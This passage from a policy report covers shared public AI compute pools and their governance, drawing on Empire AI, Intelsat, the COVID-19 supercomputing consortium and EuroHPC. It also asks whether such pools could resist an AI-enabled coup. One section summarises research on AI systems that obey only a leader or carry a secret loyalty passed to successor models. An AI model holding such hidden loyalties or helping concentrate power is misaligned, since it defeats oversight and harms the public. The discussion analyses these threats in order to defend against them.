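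SUNY is also the member best placed to gain control through the site and staff. The machines are at Buffalo, and BTPM's *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026) reports that construction of the permanent center there officially began on November 19, 2026. Harrison, the interim executive director, came from Stony Brook, another SUNY campus. None of this shows that SUNY has favored its own researchers, but the other members would find it hard to detect small favors in the queue without regular access to the usage records. The Simons Foundation also had some of this influence at first because, according to SUNY, it supplied expert staff as well as computing power.

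Gifts can also affect who benefits from equal shares. Washington Square News, New York University's student newspaper, reports that Secunda gave Cornell $10.5 million for research using Empire AI. The gift doesn't increase Cornell's allocation, but it can pay for researchers who make better use of that allocation and run additional jobs in the free, low-priority queue.

The three later members probably agreed to pay $50 million between them, or about $17 million each if they split it equally, but reports differ. Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* gives $50 million for the new members together, along with $25 million from SUNY over ten years. Washington Square News gives $50 million for each new member, or $150 million in total. State officials described these private and SUNY contributions as largely matching $90 million of new state money. The *Beacon*'s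 figures add up to $75 million, which fits that description. With the Washington Square News figure, the private and SUNY contributions would total $175 million, almost twice the state's contribution.

Both articles describe plans, not payments received. Tech:NYC's *Memo of Support* (2024) listed $125 million from private universities and donors in the original proposal, and $25 million each from SUNY and the City University of New York. It did not divide the private total by institution, so it is unclear whether the newcomers paid more or less than the founders. From May 2027, *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II* requires annual public reports on the project's total investment and the names of its partners. A contribution figure for each partner would show how far equal allocations differ from what the partners put in.

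The new New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will test the state's role. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that the center will be based at Binghamton, another SUNY campus, and use Empire AI's computers. Its more than 80 researchers will work from their home institutions, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). Wing also sits on Empire AI's board. If the researchers use their own universities' allocations, the shares will stay equal. If the center gets a separate allocation, every university could lose some computing time to a state priority, and the board would be ruling on a request from a center that one of its members helps lead.

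### How Intelsat diluted its largest member

Empire AI is too young to show what happens as a large contributor's position changes. Intelsat, an international consortium that owned communications satellites, has a much longer record. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress authorized in 1962.

The founders set each member's share of the cost according to its expected international telephone traffic, and gave it the same share of the votes. Comsat received 61%, western European members 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% together. Comsat could settle routine matters alone. Important decisions, such as budgets and major contracts, required its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat needed some European support. If the members failed to agree on certain matters within 60 days, the extra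 requirement fell to 8.5 points, which Canada, Japan and Australia could provide even if every European member objected.

The interim agreement also limited how far new members could dilute Comsat's share. They could receive at most 17% of the shares in total, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, so Comsat's could not fall below 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Comsat also managed the system. Its staff prepared the technical plans and ran the satellites, which gave it an advantage in debates about what to buy. American manufacturers won most of the contracts, and European governments wanted more of the work for their own industries.

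Intelsat moved quickly under this arrangement. Its first satellite, Early Bird, reached orbit in April 1965, less than eight months after the countries signed. Comsat had ordered the satellite before they signed, so the consortium was only partly responsible for that speed. By July 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered the world's main ocean regions, in time for the broadcast of the first Moon landing.

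The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, reduced Comsat's power in four ways:

- Each member's share now followed its actual use of the satellites, with regular adjustments.
- No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors.
- A major decision needed at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all of the governors except three, whatever their votes.
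- Comsat's role as manager ended after six years, and an international staff took over.

Under the second way to pass a decision, three or fewer governors could not block one if all the others agreed, so Comsat lost its veto even with 40% of the votes. Its share then fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s as other countries' traffic grew, and its part of the cost fell too.

A compute pool could copy the link between use, cost and votes. Members that used more GPU-hours would pay for more of the next machine and gain more say in choosing it. The payment is essential because a member could otherwise gain votes by running pointless jobs for free.

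Diluting Comsat's control took years. Negotiations on the permanent agreement began in February 1969, it took effect four years later, and Comsat remained manager until 1979. The wider board also had to reconcile more interests before it could order satellites or change prices. By the 1990s Intelsat had more than 140 member countries and faced private competitors that could decide much faster. Its members spent years negotiating a new structure before it became a private company in 2001. Dilution only partly explains this slowness, because a consortium of so many governments would have been slow under almost any rule. Later satellites were also larger and more complicated than Early Bird, so their schedules are not directly comparable with its schedule.

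As its votes declined, the United States still had power through its rockets. In the early 1970s France and Germany needed them to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. The American government agreed only if the satellites would not compete commercially with Intelsat. The dispute strengthened European support for Ariane, a rocket that first flew in 1979. AI pools that depend on American chips are in a similar position, though they may need longer to design and manufacture a competitive chip than Europe needed to build a rocket.

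### The case for giving large contributors more votes

Supporters of weighted votes argue that large contributors will leave if votes are not weighted. With one vote per member, the smaller members could decide how to spend a large contributor's money, a risk that PRACE's rules guarded against. Other members may accept an unequal vote if the alternative is no pool. In 1964, for example, the United States could have built a satellite system on its own, while the European countries did not yet have the rockets or the experience.

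The argument justifies less power than weighted votes often provide. In the four-member example, A contributes half of the resources but gets 70% of the voting power. Capping votes at 40 cuts A's voting power to 50%, which matches its contribution, and removes its veto. If A wants to protect its own machines, the pool can give it a veto over their sale or relocation without letting it block new members or changes to the queue.

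Comsat's history partly supports both sides. It remained in Intelsat after losing its majority, its veto and its management contract, which suggests that a large member will accept dilution if its costs also fall and the service is still valuable. But in 1984 the American government decided to allow competing international satellite systems, and the first private rival launched a satellite in 1988. Enthusiasm for deregulation probably mattered more than resentment over lost votes, but the government may have found it easier to support competition with a consortium that it no longer dominated.

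Some large contributors want something other than votes. New York's government provides most of Empire AI's capital but has only an observer on the board. It did, however, write the requirements for the board's membership, and it can refuse to provide more money. EuroHPC's smaller partners may accept votes that never change the outcome because they receive machine time. A pool can therefore ask what a contributor wants before offering it control.

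A pool can also limit the damage when a member leaves. EuroHPC members must give six months' notice and still owe whatever the Joint Undertaking approved or incurred before that notice. Because the Joint Undertaking owns the largest supercomputers, a departing state cannot take one with it, the way a laboratory could take back its GPUs. These rules give the remaining members time to find other money, but they may discourage a large contributor from joining unless it gets enough votes to protect what it cannot withdraw.

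## How quickly have computing pools mobilised in an emergency?

The procedures that protect a pool's members also take time. Zachariadis and colleagues describe the process at the British services DiRAC and IRIS, where technical staff check the hardware requests after a call for applications, a committee decides, and award letters go out months later. Applicants to PRACE's regular calls waited five months for an answer.

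Reviewing probably accounts for little of that time. Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that a review takes 60 to 100 hours. If they meant a single application, a DiRAC round of about 67 would keep at least two people busy for a year. They more likely meant the whole round, which five people could finish in three days. Most of the delay would then come from fixed deadlines and waiting for committees to meet. Preemption can free machines in minutes, so to act fast in an emergency, a pool mainly has to decide faster.

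### From first talks to a running job

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium mobilised in March 2020 to give researchers free time on its members' supercomputers and cloud services. The members included government laboratories, universities and companies. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped run the consortium, describe how it was set up in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*.

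| March 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–12 | IBM and others in supercomputing begin to discuss how they could help |
| 14–15 | IBM takes the idea to the Department of Energy's laboratories and two universities |
| 17 | Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, approaches the White House |
| 18 | IBM starts building a website |
| 19 | The White House and NSF ask XSEDE, an NSF program that allocates supercomputer time, to handle proposals |
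| 20 | A nine-member executive committee and the founding members are in place |
| 22 | XSEDE's submission and review process is ready, and President Trump announces the consortium |
| 23 | The website opens |
| 24 | The first proposal arrives |
| 26 | The first project starts |

The first project started nine days after Gil approached the White House and about two weeks after the first talks. Jake Taylor, who organized the effort from the White House, recalls in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* (2020) that a similar partnership for the quantum-computing industry had taken three years to build.

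Oak Ridge National Laboratory moved sooner because it had its own machine and did not have to wait for a consortium to agree. The data-center trade magazine DCD reports that the laboratory had a COVID project on Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, in early February. By the middle of that month, researchers had tested more than 8,000 compounds in simulation and posted their results. About seven weeks after the beginning of February, the consortium gave researchers anywhere a single place to apply for time on many such machines.

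### How the organizers saved time

Members agreed to a simple statement of intent rather than signing contracts with one another. Each would provide computing and expertise at no charge, take part at its own risk, and not try to influence or restrict the others. A researcher whose proposal succeeded then signed the usual access agreement with the machine's owner. The organizers expected this step to be slow, but owners gave it priority and it typically took a day or two. Taylor describes the consortium as a fast track into each partner's existing process.

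The organizers also borrowed a review system from XSEDE, the forerunner of ACCESS, whose staff adapted it in only three days. XSEDE already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year, or more than five a day. The consortium's first 100 proposals arrived over 46 days, which increased that load by around 40%. Designing the forms, recruiting staff and writing the software from scratch would have taken far longer.

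Proposals were three pages long, and the organizers wanted projects that could have an effect within six months. Reviewers considered the likely benefit, whether the method would work, whether it needed a supercomputer, and whether the team knew how to use one. Paul Dabbar, then a senior official at the Department of Energy, told DCD that reviews generally took about three days, compared with about three months for a typical grant.

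A separate committee matched approved projects to machines. It was made up of representatives of the members that supplied the machines, which gave owners a say in what ran on their hardware and probably made them more willing to join without a contract.

An executive board, which had ten members as of November 2021, had the final say. IBM provided the chair and the Department of Energy the executive director. The board met weekly at first and monthly later. A board of ten can settle a question in one meeting, but most of the consortium's members had no seat on it. The White House also vetted organizations applying to join. China, one of the largest owners of supercomputers, was not a member. Dabbar cited security and objected to how the Chinese government treats science and technology.

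The consortium also didn't have to divide machine time fairly among its members or repay those that contributed more, which are the hardest problems for a permanent pool. Its members were donors, and most of the users were outsiders. Members had not promised a minimum contribution, so each could give as little as it liked.

Such an arrangement depended on goodwill. Taylor credits the trust his office had built with laboratories and companies through earlier work on national computing strategy. Nobody had a reason to oppose research on the virus, but some might in an emergency caused by a political actor. Even with this goodwill, DCD found many of the researchers visibly tired after a few months, since they were not paid for the consortium's work and often had to keep up their other duties.

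### What the consortium's totals leave out

The founding members offered access to more than 300 petaflops of computing capacity (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Within several months the consortium grew to 43 members, with more than 600 petaflops and over 50,000 GPUs. Summit alone accounted for about 200 petaflops.

These totals measure the size of the machines, most of which had other users, rather than the time members gave. Brase and colleagues acknowledge that the consortium had no common system for recording use. XSEDE had one, but there was no time to connect the members' machines to it. A member with a huge supercomputer could therefore add a lot to the published total while contributing very little to the research. That may not matter in a short emergency, but it would make free-riding hard to detect in a pool that lasted for years.

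The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. It had received 50 proposals by April 15 and 100 by May 9. A Department of Energy presentation counts 50 active projects by May 15, so the consortium could start many projects within eight weeks. The first project started two days after it was proposed, but Brase and colleagues give no average for the rest.

### Fast access and slow results

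Brase and colleagues judge the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". The admission is credible because they were assessing their own work. Among the successes, a team at Duke University modeled how several patients could share one ventilator and applied for emergency authorization from the Food and Drug Administration. A group in San Diego published forecasts of hospital demand on a California public-health website. Researchers in Tennessee identified three approved drugs that stopped live virus from infecting cells, and two of the compounds their project had found entered clinical trials.

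Projects on patient care could have saved lives most directly, but they did less well overall. Many of the teams had little experience with supercomputers, and privacy rules restricted their use of patient data. The consortium also had weak links to hospitals and emergency services. Brase and colleagues think it could have achieved much more if it had worked early on with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

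Light legal terms allowed the consortium to start quickly, but without formal agreements on intellectual property, it could support only open research that its users were free to publish. Companies that wanted to keep their results private could not use it, which probably excluded some work on treatments. Federal supercomputers also lacked emergency-use authorizations, which agencies could have arranged beforehand.

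The three months saved by a quick review were only a small part of the time needed to produce a drug. Laboratories still had to test the candidates, and trials had to follow. Jeremy Smith, who led the screening work on Summit, told DCD that nine out of ten compounds his team predicted would bind to a target did not. The simulations still made the search cheaper by removing many poor candidates.

### Europe's fast track

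European supercomputing centers had long discussed an emergency access route, but no Europe-wide one existed when the pandemic arrived. PRACE created one within days. *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* (López, Del Debbio and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small scientific committee, drawn partly from PRACE's existing committees, began work on March 21, 2020, a day before the American announcement. The first requests arrived a couple of days later.

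| | COVID-19 consortium | PRACE fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time to a decision | About three months for a typical US grant | Five months |
| Emergency review | About three days | A few days |
| Arranging access | Typically a day or two | About a week on average |
| Proposals | More than 200 by early 2022 | 80 in four months |
| Supported | About half | Less than half |

Two separate organizations completed emergency reviews at similar speeds at the same time, which is good evidence that such reviews can be done in days. Both started with experienced reviewers and working machines, so neither case shows how fast a new pool could act.

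PRACE awarded half a billion core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour) for use over six months. That is a fifth of what a regular call awards, but López and colleagues put it at about 40% after adjusting for time, because regular projects have twice as long to use their hours.

Speed made the selection rougher. The committee decided not to support several projects doing the same thing, which spread the machine time over more approaches. López and colleagues recognize that this could favor the earliest applicants over those with the best-prepared projects. Several of the 17 proposals to screen compounds for possible drugs overlapped, and the committee supported six and insisted on laboratory tests of the results. It also had to reject opportunists who had attached the word COVID to research with no prospect of helping soon, and sometimes redirected them to the regular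 calls. A slow review discourages such applications, partly because the emergency may be over before applicants get an answer.

PRACE also relaxed its technical standards. Its regular calls require programs that can use about 1,000 processor cores at once, and many epidemiologists had never needed to write one. The committee accepted some projects below that standard and placed them at smaller national centers. López and colleagues note that the fields most likely to give useful answers quickly, such as epidemiology and the study of lockdowns, were the least ready to use supercomputers. They also concede that the program may have gained momentum too slowly to meet the urgent need. The consortium's organizers had reached a similar conclusion about patient care.

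Britain mostly lent capacity. UKRI, the national research funder, brought together DiRAC, the ARCHER supercomputer in Edinburgh and a group of regional machines. The regional machines provided 20 petaflops to the American-led consortium, about 3% of its eventual total. UKRI's account does not include review times, so its speed cannot be compared with PRACE's.

Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that funders create a permanent rapid route for British researchers' small and exploratory requests. They estimate that it would take six months to set up and cost about £30,000 a year. Facilities would monitor how these projects used their computing time instead of examining them at length beforehand. The route is not meant for emergencies, but it may help researchers get a quick answer in one, because a service that makes quick decisions every week would already have staff and forms ready, as XSEDE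 did.

### A reserve that remains a plan

The consortium's leaders wanted the United States to have a standing version of it. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (October 2021), a federal blueprint from the National Science and Technology Council, proposed a reserve that the government could call on in a national crisis. Brase and colleagues compare it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which US airlines commit aircraft for use in military emergencies. Members of the computing reserve would sign agreements before any crisis, including terms for reimbursing their costs. They would rehearse regularly and have a set procedure for activation.

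These features address most of the consortium's own criticisms. Advance agreements could cover confidential work and access to federal machines, and exercises could introduce computing specialists to disaster-response agencies. A right to reimbursement would also make members less dependent on goodwill, though someone would have to pay for it.

Almost three years later, the reserve had a pilot office but was not operating. On August 21, 2024, the office's partners held a tabletop exercise in which twenty experts, mostly from federal agencies, talked through two imagined crises, a spill of liquid natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. Cohen and Patel (2024) describe the exercise in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*.

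The participants had not settled what the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in progress, too many for the reserve to join them all, but waiting for another event on the scale of COVID-19 would leave it idle most of the time. They also discussed whether it should support research, such as predicting how volcanic ash would affect the climate, or help responders directly by planning evacuation routes. Evacuation plans have to be ready within hours, so a three-day review would be too slow.

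Legal authority was a bigger obstacle than technology. Cohen and Patel report that, even in a crisis, an agency can need months to get permission to take part or to share resources with another agency, and that permission may require a new law or an executive order. The consortium had started in days because its members mostly used powers they already had and each owner dealt directly with researchers. A reserve in which agencies exchange data and machine time would need more permissions. Some participants had to publish their data, while others had to keep theirs private. One agency had previously struggled to form private partnerships because of disputes over who would bear the legal risk.

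IDA ran the exercise, and its summary, *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), repeats the recommendation to put these authorities in place before a crisis. It also calls for more exercises and for advice from universities and companies, which had little or no role in the first exercise.

The reserve does not seem to have advanced much since. Researchers, officials and companies met in March 2025 to discuss computing for decisions in emergencies, and the *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) still describes the reserve as a "vision". That workshop is the latest activity listed by NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research and houses the pilot office. NITRD's list of members includes the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and NSF. FEMA, the main federal disaster agency, attended the exercise but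 is not on the list, even though the body is meant to improve links with disaster response.

In 2026 OpenAI revived part of the idea in a letter urging the government to secure "strategic compute", which it likened to the national petroleum reserve. The government would arrange its own access to computing before it needed it, mainly so that agencies could adopt new AI models without delay. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this. Its proposal differs from a pool whose members lend machines to outside researchers, but it addresses a weakness of the 2020 model, which relied on finding owners with spare capacity.

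### Europe's emergency clause

EuroHPC has the legal authority that the American reserve lacks. Under a policy that EuroHPC JU presented in April 2021, its governing board could vote to give a small percentage of machine time to an emergency without a call for applications. According to the Council of the European Union, the regulation adopted that July requires the executive director to grant direct access when the EU requests it for emergency services that the EU considers essential, for crisis management, or for security and defense.

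The word "must" removes two sources of delay. Nobody has to open a call or assemble reviewers, and the board, with its complicated voting rules, does not have to approve each request. But the board sets the conditions for emergency access in advance, and demanding conditions could still slow things down. The clause appears in an article on the EU's share of machine time, so it does not seem to cover the host countries' share.

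It is unclear whether the EU has ever used this power. EuroHPC has used a related rule that gives strategically important projects free access without a call. It did so for Destination Earth, a detailed digital model of the planet for studying natural processes and human activities. This shows that EuroHPC can skip its usual competition. However, Destination Earth was planned long in advance, with formal board decisions in November 2022 and March 2023, and an emergency would need a much faster decision.

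EuroHPC is better placed to respond to an emergency than it was in 2020. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, it took over application reviews from PRACE at the end of 2022, so the same organization now controls the machines, the staff and the emergency powers. A rehearsal would show how many hours pass between an EU request and the first running job.

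## Could a pool act in time against an abuse of power?

The pandemic consortium had the White House's backing, but some supporters of pooled compute are thinking of a harder emergency, in which a government, a company or a faction inside one of them uses AI to seize power. Such a group might shut everyone else out of the leading commercial models. It could not delete open weights that people had already downloaded, so universities, newspapers, local governments and volunteers could run the open models on their combined machines.

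The pool would supply inference for defense, investigation and public information. It could look for flaws in the software of courts, hospitals and election offices before an attacker found them. It could help investigators search leaked documents and payment records. When official sources were unreliable, it could translate and compare eyewitness reports.

Most rulers depend on officials, soldiers and companies that can refuse to cooperate. Under the proposal, the pool only has to help enough of them find out what is going on while refusing still makes a difference. It doesn't have to beat an army or match the plotters' computing power.

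### How AI could change a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. In the past, anyone seizing power needed many people's help, and those people could say no. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group may no longer need them. The report describes three dangers:

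- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which then passes it on to the models it helps to develop.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

One of the report's remedies is to give several independent bodies access to the same capabilities. A pool running open models would be a crude version of this.

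Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, so any estimate of how fast one would unfold must start from ordinary coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled a standard list of coups, count one as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore rush to take over broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. If Singh is right, accurate public information in the first few hours could be a pool's most useful contribution.

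South Korea resisted even faster. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Soldiers entered the parliament building, but 190 of the 300 members got inside and voted unanimously at about 1 a.m. to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of parliament's members demand it, so they didn't have to work out what the rule was.

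An elected leader can also weaken the limits on power over several years, through steps that each look lawful. A pool would have much longer to respond, but its members would probably disagree about whether a response was warranted.

### From noticing to holding out

A pool would have to notice the abuse, agree that it was an abuse, authorize a response, switch its machines over and keep them running. The table compares a pool that has prepared for these steps with one that has not.

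| Step | Closest documented cases | Prepared pool | Unprepared pool | How much is guesswork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Yoon spoke on live television; the SolarWinds hack of US agencies went unnoticed for about nine months | Minutes if open, months if hidden | The same | Little for open abuses, a lot for hidden ones |
| Agreeing | South Korea's parliament took two and a half hours; American universities discussed a defense compact for months without forming it | Hours to days | Months, or never | Some, because neither case was a compute pool |
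| Authorizing | The COVID-19 consortium started its first project nine days after approaching the White House | Hours | A week to several months | Mostly guesswork for a prepared pool |
| Switching machines | Preemption takes minutes; arranging access in the pandemic took a day or two | Less than a day | Two days to two weeks | Some, because the software may not be ready |
| Continuing | Columbia University accepted many federal demands two weeks after losing about $400 million in grants and contracts | Weeks to months | Days to weeks | Almost entirely guesswork |

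A prepared pool could plausibly have its machines working within one to three days of an open seizure of power. That would be too late for a confrontation like South Korea's, but within the seven days that Powell and Thyne use. An unprepared pool could miss the whole event while its members argued. Preparation helps little against hidden abuses, such as a model with a secret loyalty, because members would not know there was anything to discuss.

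### Why agreement is the hard step

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (2014, first printed in 1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models how citizens defend their rights as a coordination problem. A ruler decides whether to violate the rights of one of two groups of citizens, and each group then decides whether to resist. The ruler backs down only if both groups resist. A group that resists alone fails and is worse off for having tried.

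The groups may fail to coordinate even if both value their rights, because they disagree about which acts count as violations. The ruler can make this worse by harming one group and sharing the gains with the other. Weingast's solution is a limit that both groups recognize, such as a rule in a constitution. The groups can have very different values and still use the same rule to decide when to resist. If the ruler knows that both will resist a violation, respecting the limit is in the ruler's interest.

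A pool has the same problem. Suppose five universities must each decide whether to use their share of the machines against an apparent abuse, and the effort succeeds only if at least three act. A university that acts gains 4 if the effort succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, because the government retaliates. A university that holds back gains 3 if the others succeed, since it shares the benefit but loses standing in the pool.

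| Other universities that act | If this one acts | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Loses 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Gains 4 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | Gains 4 | Gains 3 |

Each university does best by acting if at least two others will, and by holding back otherwise. No university therefore has a reason to change its choice alone when all five act or when none does. If a university lost no standing by holding back, it would also be tempted to let three others take the risk.

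No university knows for certain what the others will do. The next table assumes that each of the other four acts independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each other university acts | Chance that at least two act | Average payoff from acting | Average payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.6% | 3.96 | 2.84 |
| 60% | 82% | 2.21 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 35% | −2.52 | 0.25 |

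At 50%, a university that is sure it is witnessing an abuse still does not act, because it doubts that enough others see the abuse too. A clear rule could raise that figure to 90% without changing anyone's values or courage.

Now suppose the figure is 60%, and the government publicly promises one university a large grant to stay out. Each of the other four then needs two partners from only three candidates. Acting is now worth 0.48 on average and holding back is worth 0.65, so all four hold back, and the government has stopped all five universities with a grant to one.

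### The university compacts of 2025

American universities came close to testing this in 2025, when the Trump administration was cancelling or freezing research money at individual universities. On March 28, the Rutgers University senate proposed a mutual defense compact for the Big Ten, an athletic conference of 18 large universities that also cooperate academically. Paul Boxer, the psychology professor who wrote the resolution with the chemist David Salas-de la Cruz, wanted a NATO-style coalition, according to Crosnoe (2025).

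The version passed at Ohio State University declares that an infringement against one member "shall be considered an infringement against all". Universities would put meaningful sums into a "shared or distributed defense fund" to give immediate support to any member under political or legal attack. They would also lend one another lawyers, governance experts and public-affairs staff. The counterweight proposal is much like this, with GPU-hours in place of money and lawyers.

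Faculty bodies agreed quickly. By early May, senates at 14 of the 18 universities had passed similar resolutions, according to the American Association of University Professors' article *Mutual Defense Across Higher Education in the Second Trump Era*. Minnesota's senate voted 139 to 6 in favor, according to the Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Senate approves resolution to unify Big Ten schools against Trump actions*. The National Council of Faculty Senates endorsed the model later that month. Iowa's faculty preferred a statement of values, which 12 university governance bodies had backed, according to the Corridor Business Journal.

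But senates do not control their universities' budgets or lawyers, and the administrators who do were much more cautious. Ohio State's spokesman said that joining a common defense fund was "not legally permissible" (WOSU, 2025). The University of Wisconsin–Madison told WPR that it would explore collaborations "within the bounds of Wisconsin law". The Big Ten Academic Alliance, the universities' existing partnership, said that it had not endorsed the resolutions and that they did not bind any member.

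Michigan State's president expected Big Ten leaders to discuss the proposed compact at a meeting in late May, according to The State News (2025). Nearly six months later, none of the presidents had initiated it. The University of Maryland's president supported his senate's wishes but thought he did not need to sign on to show it, according to the student newspaper, The Diamondback (2025). At Rutgers, where the idea began, the senate also voted to join a compact among New Jersey's colleges. In his reply, *Response to Senate Resolution on NJ MADC* (Tate, 2025), President William Tate thanks the senate for the information, asks it to keep the administration informed, and commits no money or staff.

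The universities had practical reasons to hesitate. Some states restrict spending for outside purposes, and lawyers cannot practice in every state. Joining could also make a university a target, as the AAUP article acknowledges, though its author helped lead a senate that had backed the compact. The University of Virginia's president resigned in June under political pressure, writing that he could not decide on his own to fight the federal government to save his job.

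A second reason was that people disagreed about what was happening. Supporters of the compacts believed the government was attacking universities' independence. Writing as the AAUP's general counsel in *AAUP Legal Update*, Dubal (2026) accuses the administration of turning federal funding into "leverage for ideological control". The administration presented its actions as enforcing civil rights law and ending discrimination, including discrimination against conservative ideas. Its agreements with Brown and Columbia restored research funding and closed investigations into alleged discrimination, according to Fortune (2025).

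Critics also doubted that the compacts were neutral defenses of academic freedom. Campus Reform, a conservative news site, noted in *Trump’s academic excellence compact triggers faculty resistance in Colorado* that one such compact did not mention intellectual diversity or the protection of conservative speech. WFIN's *Campus activists push for anti-Trump ‘mutual defense compact’ of major universities* quotes a professor as saying that "the left has discovered free speech".

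Faculty who opposed government interference could still disagree about tactics. The University of Denver's senate received a motion to join Colorado's compact in April 2025 and passed it in November. Two leaders of the professors' association in Colorado blamed the delay on a slow senate and said opponents had tried to remove the promise of resources. In *Can Faculty Senates and AAUP Chapters Work Together?*, Saitta (2026), who was the senate's president that spring, blames the delay mainly on a campaign for votes of no confidence in the chancellor. He says members asked what kind of resources would be provided and by whom, but never tried to remove them. He also defends some compliance with government directives as a prudent way to protect scholarships for minority and working-class students.

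### When universities did act quickly

In other cases that year, universities responded within days. The Department of Energy announced a cap on research overheads on April 11, and three national associations and nine universities sued three days later. The cap affected many universities at once, and the associations already had lawyers and a mandate to act.

On October 1, 2025, the Trump administration offered nine universities preferential access to research funding if they adopted policies on admissions, international enrollment and diversity programs. MIT's president challenged the terms in a letter on October 10, according to Axios' *Colleges turn down Trump's "compact" agreement offer* (2025). Seven of the nine had refused by late October, according to Neely's *Trump's 'Compact' Faces Broad Opposition* (2025). Reichman, a critic of the administration, writes in *A Sneakier Attempt at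 Extortion* (2026) that only three smaller, conservative-leaning institutions outside the original nine offered to sign. The dispute continued in 2026, when the Education Department issued a new call to university presidents and boards.

Everyone could read the same offer, which probably made it easier to refuse, as Weingast's model would predict. But refusing was also a smaller commitment than joining a defense compact, because a university could refuse alone, without paying into a fund or promising to defend anyone. Signing carried risks too, since Fortune reports that California's governor and Virginia Democrats threatened to cut state funding to universities that signed. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a clear demand from the effect of a smaller commitment.

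The lawsuit may be the most useful precedent for a compute pool. The universities already had an alliance whose staff could act for them, so they did not have to found one during a crisis. It would still be harder for a pool to act if the government threatened its members one at a time.

### How much computing could the pool bring?

Empire AI's 6.3 million service units a year equal about 720 H100s running all year (6.3 million ÷ 8,760 hours). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers using satellite images and permits, estimates the largest sites' capacity in H100 equivalents.

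| Data center | Owner or main user | H100 equivalents | Multiple of Empire AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 2,050 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 1,420 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,140 |

Colossus 2 at full capacity could do Empire AI's yearly work in a little over four hours. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Service units may also undercount Empire AI's newer GPUs. Neither error would much change the gap, which is more than a thousandfold.

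Adding more public machines doesn't close the gap either. Empire AI, Britain's Isambard-AI and the American national pilot have roughly 11,000 comparable chips between them, and Colossus 2 has about 130 times as many. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a pool that buys nothing for two years will fall behind the largest site by another factor of 11.

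The gap matters less for searching leaked documents than for answering the public's questions. If each server of eight GPUs can process 5,000 tokens a second with a large open model, Empire AI, which has the equivalent of 90 such servers, could process a million leaked pages, at 1,000 tokens each, in about 37 minutes. A shortage of people to check the findings would probably limit an investigation before a shortage of GPUs did. Answering the public's questions would need more capacity, but the pool could limit the length of answers or serve journalists first.

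Cyber defense is much harder because an attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find and repair as many as they can. Plotters with a thousand times the compute and a better model could search for flaws faster than the pool. The pool might still protect a few essential systems, especially if their owners gave it source code that the attackers did not have.

A pool may also lack permission to handle the relevant data. Columbia University tells its researchers that Empire AI is not certified for sensitive data, such as health records, though it expects part of the system to comply by late 2026 or early 2027. Leaked files often contain private information, so investigators could face this obstacle from the start.

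### Triggers agreed in advance

Before any crisis, members could write down which events would allow an emergency response. The list might include soldiers preventing a legislature from meeting, an executive openly defying a final court judgment, or officials cancelling a scheduled election without legal authority. People with different politics can usually tell whether these things have happened.

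*Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024) offers some theoretical support for detailed lists. It argues that Islamic law covered far more of life than Western law did, which made it easier for citizens to identify abuses by rulers and act together against them. The paper models why certain political ideas did not develop, so it is only indirect evidence about a computing pool. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) gives a fuller account of this coordination, in which a recognized institution classifies conduct as wrongful and ordinary people do much of the enforcing. A pool could similarly let a panel of retired judges from several countries decide whether a trigger had occurred.

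Plotters can read the list of triggers and may stop just short of each one. An AI-enabled seizure of power might not involve soldiers or a cancelled election. Broader triggers would cover more of these cases but would bring back the disagreement that the list was meant to prevent.

False alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones because real seizures of power are rare. Suppose a country has one real attempt in fifty years and two confusing political crises every year. A trigger that catches 95% of real attempts and misfires in 5% of the other crises would produce about one correct alarm and five false ones. Members might well start ignoring alarms after the third false one.

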